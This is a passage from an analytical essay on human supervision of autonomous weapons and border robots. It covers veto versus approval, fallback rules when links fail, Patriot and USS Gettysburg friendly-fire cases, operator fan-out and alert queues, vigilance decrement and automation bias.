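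A supervisor has to do nearly the same work to veto a shot as to approve it, so if she lacks the 27 seconds needed for an informed approval, she can't make an informed veto either. People who favour automatic fire often argue that approval is too slow. This is a serious argument for ballistic missiles, and Hawley accepts that intercepting one is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step. Speed can be a reason to let a machine act without an informed human decision, and doing so may be the best choice available against a salvo of missiles, but that is not a reason to call the result human control.

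A supervisor could still press stop on a hunch if her superiors accept unnecessary stops. Otherwise she has to identify the target first, which takes the full 27 seconds.

The argument from speed hardly applies to someone on foot, unless they have a rifle. A rifle can kill from several hundred metres away, so walking speed is a poor guide to how soon the person becomes dangerous, and guards in a post may have to respond within seconds. But if only a robot or an unstaffed tower is within range, waiting risks equipment rather than a guard's life.

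### When the link fails

Approval and veto also differ when the link between the supervisor and the machine fails. A machine that needs her approval does not take the step, because the approval cannot reach it. If she has only a veto, a machine that treats silence as consent carries on, because she cannot tell it to stop. Radio jamming, which both armies in Ukraine routinely use, could then remove her control without anyone touching the machine.

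Designers can guard against this by having the control station send a steady signal and programming the machine to change its behaviour when the signal stops. The signal shows only that the link works, since the station can send it while the supervisor is asleep. Designers must also choose what the machine does when the signal stops, and each of the four obvious rules has a drawback.

| Rule | What the machine does | Where it fits | What can go wrong |
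|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts and locks any weapon | Ground robots and fixed guns | A drone cannot simply stop in the air; thieves can take a stranded robot; a jammer can shut down the patrol |
| Return | Goes back to base by a set route | Drones with enough battery | Jamming may also block satellite navigation; the drone abandons whoever it was following, including someone who needs help |
| Hold | Stays in place, keeps watching and takes no new step | Short interruptions | The battery runs down, so the machine needs a second rule |
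| Continue | Carries on with its last orders | Filming and mapping | An armed machine can fire with nobody able to stop it |

The rule for what a machine does when it loses contact with its operator can differ by function. An armed robot could drive home on its own while its gun stayed locked. For the gun, "continue" is the only rule that gives up human control entirely. It is also the rule an army has most reason to want, because an enemy who knows that jamming disarms the gun will jam it before attacking. At a border in peacetime, locking the gun only leaves a gap that guards have to cover in person.

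A slow link can be more dangerous than a lost one. If the delays in the drone example grow from 9 seconds to 30, the supervisor has 20 seconds for a 27-second task, but no fallback begins because the steady signal still arrives. She may not realise that her picture is out of date. It would be safer to program the machine to treat any delay above a fixed limit as a lost link.

Requiring approval protects people during a communications failure only if the machine physically cannot act without it. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts relay, the operator tried to ask his superiors for authorisation, but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. He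 had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and he fired. His orders may have required approval, but only a lock that his superiors controlled would have prevented him from firing without it.

This account comes from the side that fired, and it is unclear whether the launcher was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have misclassified the airliner as one.

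### The Patriot shootdowns

Air defence has the longest record of people holding a veto over weapons. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers near-full automation a sensible choice for Safeguard, but the Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies where it is much easier to misidentify an object. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came out of the war confident in it. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it, but he writes that he "got nowhere".

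On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Tornado's descent had matched the software's very broad criteria for such a missile. The crew checked for a reply from the transponder that automatically identifies friendly aircraft, but got none because the transponder had a fault that the airmen did not know about.

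The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched. Bode and Watts write that the US used the Patriot in automatic mode in this war, but in the British account the soldiers fired the missile themselves, so they did more than fail to use a veto. They had more than twice the 27 seconds in the illustration above, but they lacked information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

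According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US military's own investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules, and nobody was disciplined.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. No missile was coming, and Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference.

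The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. An interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own sensor and found a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The commanders had tried to turn a veto into something like approval by adding a step that only a person could take. This failed because the officer did not know that taking the step meant approving a launch. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so he still had a veto after the launch, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not used it. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had acted as they were trained. He thinks they probably never knew for certain that they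 had fired at an aircraft.

Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion hit friendly aircraft, and automation contributed to the three resulting deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared nine enemy ballistic missiles with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It found that a largely automatic procedure, though necessary under heavy missile attack, was poorly suited to these conditions, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles and none did any damage, so automation may well have helped to save lives.

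After the second shootdown, the Air Force tried to prevent another by requiring Patriot crews to get its specific authorisation for every shot. Hawley writes that this took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give permission. No more missiles came, so the new rule harmed no one.

### What a veto did to the operators

US rules had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but in Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if someone was sitting at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The design is part of the problem, because automatic mode is close to all or nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence the software, short of halting it. The Army had also cut training and put less experienced soldiers at the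 controls after 1991, believing that automation required less skill. Hawley thinks it requires more, because the operator has to know the software well enough to recognise when it is wrong.

The Army has since changed the procedures and trains crews on cases like those of 2003. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. He would keep automatic mode, because a crew that interferes too much during a mass missile attack can also get people killed.

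Bode and Watts found the same pattern beyond the Patriot. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied several disasters in detail. As software took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to monitoring it, and their remaining role became minimal and impossibly complex. They have little to do until the software fails, and then must work out why within seconds. Bode and Watts argue that even where the rules require an operator's approval, it can in practice become a time-limited veto once the system runs at machine speed. They also argue that decades of such practice have quietly led armies to regard this reduced role as normal, while diplomats in Geneva debate what the role should be.

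Bode and Huelss offer stronger evidence on how vetoes fail than on how often they fail, because they chose cases in which someone had shot down the wrong aircraft. When an operator correctly stops a shot, there is no crash to investigate. Bode and Huelss do mention one famous refusal, by Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who rightly doubted a computer's warning of a nuclear attack. They add that an operator who has only the software's conclusion has little basis for such doubt.

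Approval does not solve that problem. It determines what happens when nobody decides, but does little for a person who decides on bad information. In December 2024 the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on two US Navy jets that his crew had mistaken for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis in Yemen. One jet's crew ejected before a missile hit it, and another missile passed just behind the second jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's data link had been unreliable for weeks and that its friend-or-foe system was not working, which the sailors on watch did not know. Others called for a ceasefire, but the crew did not hear the calls or ignored them. Navy investigators blamed the captain's decision, but also found that people at several levels could have prevented it.

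### From missiles to people on foot

Some of the conditions behind the Patriot shootdowns are worse at a border. Nearly everyone a border sensor detects is harmless, but people on foot carry no transponder that could identify them as harmless to the software. A remote post with a single radio link is also much like a Patriot battery whose communications equipment has not arrived.

The main justification for the Patriot's automatic mode is the speed of incoming missiles, which does not apply to people crossing a border. The closest parallel is defence against drones. A human veto is easier to defend there because 41 seconds are available and no one is aboard the target, provided that the software can reliably tell a drone from a small aeroplane.

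Supporters of on-the-loop control can reply that air defence is an unfair test, because operators there have too little time to use a veto, while most border work is slow. For many tasks they are right. If a docked drone launches automatically after an alert, the supervisor can call it back at any point in its flight, and a mistaken launch uses some battery and may intrude on someone's privacy. When an action is reversible, the supervisor can veto it for as long as it continues. Sometimes proceeding is also the safer default. If a camera finds someone who has collapsed in the heat, the system should alert a rescue team unless a person cancels the call, because if the alert needed approval, an inattentive operator would leave the person without help.

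A gunshot cannot be undone. When someone approaches slowly, the gun's supervisor has time to veto a shot, but she has just as much time to approve or refuse each one. If she is distracted, requiring her approval leaves the person unharmed. Choosing a veto here gives the agency no speed it needs, though it does save the supervisor's attention, which becomes scarce when one person has to handle a queue of alerts from many machines.

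## How many machines one person can supervise

An agency saves on wages when one person supervises several robots, but each extra robot takes some of the attention that person needs to approve or veto the robots' actions. Researchers have tried since the early 2000s to work out how many machines one person can handle. Their answers range from one to more than a hundred, partly because they disagree about what counts as handling a machine.

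### From steering to supervising

A person flying one drone by hand chooses every turn and watches its video feed constantly. In *supervisory control*, which the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to develop, the person gives the machine a goal, lets it work out the steps, and takes over when something goes wrong. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a report for Boeing, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) noted that people increasingly had to manage several such processes at once.

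A person supervising a dozen border drones marks the areas to search and sets limits on how far a drone may follow someone. She also sorts alerts, dismissing one caused by a cow and sending agents to respond to one caused by a group of people on foot. She spends the rest of her time on exceptions, such as a drone that has lost its link or a ground robot stuck in a ditch.

A supervisor mostly sees the machines that have reported a problem, so she no longer observes normal operation the way a driver sees an empty road. A drone that is smoothly following the wrong person reports no problem, so she may never look at its video.

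Designers leave out much of this detail on purpose. Julie Adams, a roboticist who studied one of the largest robot swarms yet flown, argues in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that too much information overloads an operator. She compares a good display to a cash machine, which customers can use without knowing how the bank moves their money. The comparison works well for routine jobs such as replacing a drone that has a low battery, but less well for classifying people. A bank customer can check the machine by counting the notes, while a supervisor who receives only an icon for "armed person" has no way to check whether it is right.

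### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The usual way to estimate how many machines a person can supervise comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. A robot's performance usually declines after its operator looks away, because the robot reaches an obstacle or drifts off course. The *neglect time* is how long performance stays above some minimum acceptable level. The *interaction time* is how long the operator must then spend to bring it back up.

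Suppose, as an illustration, that a patrol robot has a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2. Every 12 minutes it needs 2 minutes of attention, or one sixth of its operator's time. She could therefore supervise six such robots. This number is the *fan-out*:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With these numbers, she can supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots. While the first robot runs by itself for 10 minutes, she can spend 2 minutes on each of the other five, and she returns to the first just as it needs her. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the same idea to work out when an operator has enough free time for more robots or other tasks.

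Olsen and Goodrich warn that it is easy to improve these numbers without improving the robot. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises even though it gets less done. A more capable robot may need such elaborate instructions that the added interaction time cancels the gain. Neglect time also depends on the robot's surroundings. A robot that can work unattended for 10 minutes on open ground may need help every minute among rocks and trees.

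Performance measures can also mislead. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its target quickly and then turns out to be in a dead end. A border drone could likewise score well for keeping a person in view when it should have left that person alone.

The basic formula assumes that robots never need help at the same moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so other machines have to wait. A machine waits in a queue if the operator is busy with another, and it also waits if she hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the formula:

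fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits one minute for attention, fan-out falls from 6 to 10 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 4. The formula counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of work. That penalty seems too large when the operator spends the minute on another robot, but not when she hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on the number of machines a person can control, not as an exact prediction.

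### A queue of alerts

The waiting time in this formula is fixed, but in practice it grows as the agency adds machines. Queueing theory can be used to calculate how fast it grows.

In another illustration, each surveillance tower sends an operator 3 alerts an hour, at random moments. She takes 50 seconds on average to deal with one, even if it is a false alarm, and handles them in order of arrival. She can therefore deal with at most 72 an hour. If her handling times vary in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes, with many short ones and a few long ones, the average wait before she starts on an alert is:

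average wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

| Towers | Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 50% | 50 seconds |
| 16 | 48 | 67% | 100 seconds |
| 20 | 60 | 83% | 250 seconds |
| 23 | 69 | 96% | about 19 minutes |
| 24 | 72 | 100% | grows without limit |

With 12 towers, the operator is idle half the time, but an alert still waits 50 seconds on average because several sometimes arrive together. With 20 towers, she is less than twice as busy, but the average wait is five times as long. If every alert took exactly 50 seconds to handle, the waits would be half as long, but the queue would still grow without limit at 24 towers.

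These waits reduce the time available for a veto. In the earlier example of a drone flying towards a border post, the supervisor had 14 seconds to spare. If the alert about that drone joined the queue from 12 towers, it would have about a 43 percent chance of waiting longer than that, which would make her veto too late. This could happen even though she has nothing to do for half of her shift.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance declined significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying below that level would limit this operator to 16 towers. That limit is sensible for the operator's workload, but the average alert at 16 towers waits 100 seconds, so an urgent one might not be answered in time.

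Averages can make a large fleet look easy to supervise. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, estimates that one operator helping ten robots whenever they fail would be busy 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time on average, depending on the task. The paper adds that these averages place no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Border alerts are probably more clustered than the random arrivals described above, since one group of walkers can set off several towers. Smugglers could also send a few people ahead to keep the operator busy.

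### What happened when researchers added machines

Cummings and Mitchell tested their ideas on 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, who each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew themselves to targets, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, with 7 sudden changes in one and 13 in the other. The participants were split into groups of three, and each group used a different version of the software. The four versions ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

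Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits that occurred because the operator hadn't noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. Some drones circled because the operator had forgotten to fire, and others flew into a danger zone while the operator did nothing. When Cummings and Mitchell included all the waits in their formula for the busier session, estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with the software that left the operator only a veto. Three people per version is too few for exact figures, but the result suggests that reducing an operator's work does not ensure that she notices what still needs her attention.

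The largest numbers come from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied its final exercise, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed small drones and ground robots that searched the town for people and devices. On the main days the swarm had 81 to 93 physical robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander seldom steered any of them. He launched a plan the team had prepared, or gave an order such as "survey this building", and software chose which robots would go.

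Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title "Yes!" They used heart rate, breathing, speech and other signals to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Only 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates were above the overload threshold, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams said in the interview that the overloads typically lasted three to five minutes and came in very stressful situations, such as a day of high winds. A supervisor who is overloaded for only 3 percent of a shift may therefore be overloaded when people most need her judgement.

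The evidence has other limits that matter for border security. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped build the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the estimate of visual workload came from a model of a different task. Other people changed batteries and watched for accidents, so the ratio of robots to staff was much lower than 100 to 1.

More importantly, the commanders did not have to work out who anyone was. Printed tags, somewhat like barcodes, stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, and the robots looked up each tag in a table. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition would make more mistakes and might add to the workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact. At one point the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute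 out of date, and the commander kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," he said afterwards. OFFSET therefore provides good evidence that one person can launch and direct a hundred robots, but hardly any that one person can judge what they have found.

Supervisors of much smaller fleets also lose track of their machines. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional city. The pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings, in seven-minute sessions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. At three points the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why. The average score for awareness of the drones' condition, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Ratings of mental workload on a ten-point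 scale rose from 4.2 to 6.3.

The fleet's total output rose from about 198 inspected points with five drones to about 480 with fifteen, although the average per drone fell from 39.6 to 32.1. A manager who looked only at inspections would therefore choose fifteen drones, even though the pilots knew more about what was happening when they had five. One pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator. With larger fleets, the pilots stopped improving the drones' routes and mostly responded to alarms. The sample was only six people, and their scores varied a good deal, but an agency that measures a patrol by miles covered should expect this trade-off.

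### Software that sorts alerts for the operator

Some newer systems are designed to protect the operator's attention by interrupting her less. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), software learned from earlier missions when a robot should call a human. The robot tends to call when it is unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help would probably make a difference. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the objects it had detected.

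| | No alerts | Alerts from fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10. The learned version interrupted people about a third less often, and 63 percent of its alerts led to a useful intervention, compared with 47 percent under the fixed rules. This result is encouraging for one robot, but Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the harder case in which several robots need one person's attention at once.

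Calling a person helps only if that person knows what to do. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* used data from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), in which robots did not cover significantly more area after a novice intervened than when they worked alone. Experts did improve the results. In one of the four test settings, the robot did better without any human help.

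Other assistants summarise what a fleet has found. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types a request, such as to check some houses for a possible fire. The system plans a search using up to five drones and returns the location of each incident it finds, with supporting camera images. This could replace several video streams with a short list, but the tests involved no human operators, so the effect on workload is still a hypothesis. Like the alerts from a border tower, the list leaves out anything the software missed.

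Advice can take up attention too. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones. During the busier session, they took significantly longer to notice problems than users of the version with a veto.

### Does better autonomy raise the limit?

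Engineers often reply that these limits will rise as machines improve. *GURU* (2026), which proposes an AI system for military and engineering work, argues that a person giving orders one at a time cannot keep choosing routes, preventing collisions and repairing radio links for a whole team of aircraft, so software has to do much of this. The paper cites DARPA's CODE programme, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some trials took place while communications were offline. Those trials are good evidence that aircraft can carry on without a supervisor, but not of human control, because the commander could not have stopped anything during the outage.

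Better autonomy increases fan-out in the formula. If better software extends the neglect time of the robot in the first example from 10 minutes to 58 minutes, while interaction still takes 2 minutes, fan-out rises from 6 to 30.

Suppose that each robot meets four people an hour, and that a supervisor needs two minutes per encounter to judge whether the person needs help, whether the robot has misclassified what they are doing, and whether it should keep following them. Thirty robots would meet 120 people an hour, which would require four hours of judgement every hour. Keeping thirty robots running already takes up all the supervisor's time, so she could not judge any of these encounters.

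If the operator has to judge every encounter, each robot needs 10 minutes of her time an hour, 2 for upkeep and 8 for the people it meets, so she can supervise six robots. Even if the robots needed no upkeep, she could supervise only seven. Once upkeep takes this little time, the limit depends mostly on how many people the robots meet, and a longer neglect time barely raises it.

The same improvement helps a great deal if the agency keeps the fleet small. With the old software, six robots took up all the supervisor's time. With the new software, they take 12 minutes an hour, which leaves 48 minutes for the 24 people they meet, or two minutes each. Autonomy can therefore preserve human judgement, provided the agency uses the freed time for people rather than for more robots. An agency that automates because it is short of staff will be tempted to add robots instead.

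One argument for larger fleets is that most encounters need no judgement, so software could refer only the difficult ones to the supervisor. If it referred one in ten, the supervisor could handle 21 robots, but software would handle the other nine encounters alone. That may be fine if a robot drives past a hiker and takes no further action. But if it follows people, blocks their way or orders them to stop, no person has made that decision.

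Much also depends on which situations the software has learned to refer to a person. Jiang and colleagues rewarded their software mainly for progress in exploring, which suits a robot in a tunnel. A border robot trained with the same reward would probably ask for help when a fence blocked its way, but not while it was steadily following a frightened child. An agency would have to train it with a different reward, and somebody would first have to write down which encounters deserve a person's attention.

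People can also catch mistakes that machines don't report. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in a DARPA contest to search tunnels and caves, where the rules allowed one human supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at its first event the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The supervisor's workload grew substantially with the fleet, and the team had to improve the displays to reduce it. A supervisor with thirty robots, all apparently working well, would be much less likely to spot such errors.

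### Limits, teams and handovers

The most obvious remedy is to limit the number of machines per operator, which an inspector can check by counting, but the right limit is hard to choose. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the manageable swarm size varies so widely with the task, the display and the robots' behaviour that a universal figure is impractical. The manageable number can also change within a shift. If the alerts in the queue example double at night to six an hour from each tower, the 70 percent limit falls from 16 towers to 8.

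A better rule would limit how busy an operator may be and how long an urgent alert may wait, and would require the agency to record both. A fixed maximum number of machines per operator would still be a useful backstop, since agencies can argue about how to measure workload. The maximum should be much stricter for armed robots. While an armed robot has a person in view and could use force, its operator should supervise no other machine, because a second task can easily use up the short time available for a veto, as in the queue example. Any published ratio of machines to people should also count the whole crew, including those who change the batteries.

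Urgent alerts could go first. A possible shooting would then interrupt a check on a cow and would wait only if two emergencies came at once. The operator would still need time to reorient herself, which Cummings and Mitchell thought important but could not measure separately.

Sharing alerts among several operators can shorten waits considerably without extra staff. In the queue example, the average alert waits 50 seconds when two operators each cover 12 towers separately. If they take alerts from all 24 towers in a single queue, the average wait falls to about 17 seconds, because one can often answer while the other is busy. The drawback is that neither operator knows any stretch of the border as well as before. Even if this added 10 seconds to the time needed to handle each alert, the average wait would be about 34 seconds, so sharing would still be worthwhile.

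Teams need clear boundaries, however. During the last OFFSET shift, the two commanders ran the swarm together and divided the town between them. One found his work easier, but the other found it harder, partly because he had to work out whether his own orders or his colleague's had caused events near the dividing line. With armed machines, such doubt could lead each supervisor to assume that the other will use the veto.

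Some researchers want software to move work from a tired operator to a fresher one. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) tests a version of this in which sensors track two people who share the monitoring of security cameras, up to five each.

Experiments by Hunt and colleagues suggest that the timing of such handovers matters. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly, participants tended to report a higher workload than people who had been watching the smaller number all along. When the number jumped by eight or more, accuracy fell. Spotting a missing drone in a short clip differs greatly from supervising a patrol, but the results support handing machines over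 early and a few at a time, before the first operator is overloaded.

Machines can also do something safe while they wait for a supervisor. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a system for self-steering ships in which an AI model recognises hazards, such as a flag warning of a diver, and chooses a cautious manoeuvre to follow until a person takes over. A border robot could likewise stop at a distance and keep its loudspeaker off until its supervisor was free. The delay would then be far less dangerous, though the person in front of the robot would have to wait too.

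In aviation, the law already limits the ratio. Part 107, the basic US rule for small drones, allows a remote pilot to fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Adams said that the need for such approval also holds back the use of drone fleets against wildfires, and that OFFSET could fly its swarm because it used military airspace. She hopes that results like hers will persuade the FAA to let one person supervise many more drones.

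Such approvals mainly concern whether drones will hit something or fall on someone. A drone can keep a safe distance from every aircraft and building and still spend an hour following a family that has done nothing wrong. A border agency with permission to fly twenty drones per pilot would still need to work out how many people one pilot can properly judge in an hour.

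## Why supervisors stop noticing

A supervisor whose workload is well within her limits can still miss what is on her screen. People notice less after a long watch, when the thing they are looking for is rare, and when a machine has usually been right. After hours of doing nothing, they can also be slow to understand what they see. All four effects can occur in one shift on a quiet border, but psychologists study them separately because their causes and remedies differ.

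### The long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a study of the problem in 1943 at the Royal Air Force's request. In his "Clock Test", people watched a pointer move in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour session, then more slowly. In many later experiments, at least half of the total loss came within the first 15 minutes.

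Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. One explanation is that a watcher becomes worse at telling a signal from the background. Another is that she sees as well as ever but wants stronger evidence before she reports anything. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing her correct reports with her false ones:

sensitivity = z(share of real signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported)

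Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, a guard starts her shift by reporting 80 percent of the people on her screen and 10 percent of the animals, which is a sensitivity of about 2.1. Two hours later she reports 60 percent of the people. If her false reports have fallen to about 3 percent, her sensitivity is still 2.1 and she has just become more cautious. If they are still at 10 percent, her sensitivity has dropped to about 1.5. More feedback might correct her caution, but lost sensitivity calls for rest or a better picture. An agency that counts only detections cannot tell which remedy she needs. *Beyond detection rate* finds the same weakness in laboratory research.

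Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers miss more over time because they become more cautious about reporting or because they become less sensitive to signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments. Most of the early ones found growing caution, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell as well. That result is now in doubt, partly because people in many of these studies made so few false reports that sensitivity is hard to estimate. Klein and Feltmate also discuss the simpler possibility that watchers daydream or glance away for a while, and make no reports, true or false, during that time.

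Adding screens does not reliably improve or worsen monitoring. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources of signals, performance hardly declined over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout. A border operator whose detection rate holds steady may therefore still be missing many people.

### When almost nothing is a target

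Rarity makes people more likely to miss a target, even when they are fresh and can look for as long as they like. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

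Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists. They spread the images over nine months, so only about 1 percent of what the radiologists saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, but one would expect doctors to try harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

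People may miss a far larger share of targets when the targets are even rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

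People who expect to find nothing tend to stop searching sooner and to demand more evidence before they call something a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can also get into the habit of reporting "nothing there", and then do so too quickly. They can often correct the resulting misses if they get the chance, so a border agency should give its operators an undo button for dismissed alerts.

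A supervisor with a veto is watching for a rare event, the machine's mistake. Suppose a gun's software proposes to fire 1,000 times, 50 of them at the wrong person, and the supervisor catches 80 percent of these mistakes. Ten get through. Engineers then improve the software until it makes only 10 mistakes. If the supervisor now catches 30 percent, because she hardly ever sees one, seven get through. The people in front of the gun are only a little safer, even though the software makes a fifth as many mistakes.

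### A machine that is usually right

An operator is *complacent* when she checks an automated system less often than she should and performance suffers. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both and traced them to a lack of attention. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, which draws on their work, adds that both tend to get worse under a high workload.

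Supervisors are partly right to monitor reliable automation less closely. Someone who has four screens to watch as well as one reliable machine should spend less time checking the machine. But people seem to check it too little. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment that varied the automation's reliability. People caught more of its failures when it failed more often, but even then they caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

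In 2003, the Patriot crews who had learned to trust their system were following its advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how ordinary people respond to such advice. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

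People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving advice from the AI. The figure was 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. Their figures include changes for the better, so they measure reliance on AI more than bias.

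*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked at bad advice separately. In May 2025, it gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8.3 percent of the time, while the comparison group did so about 18.2 percent of the time. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores. When the AI was right, the two groups were about equally likely to stick with their own answers.

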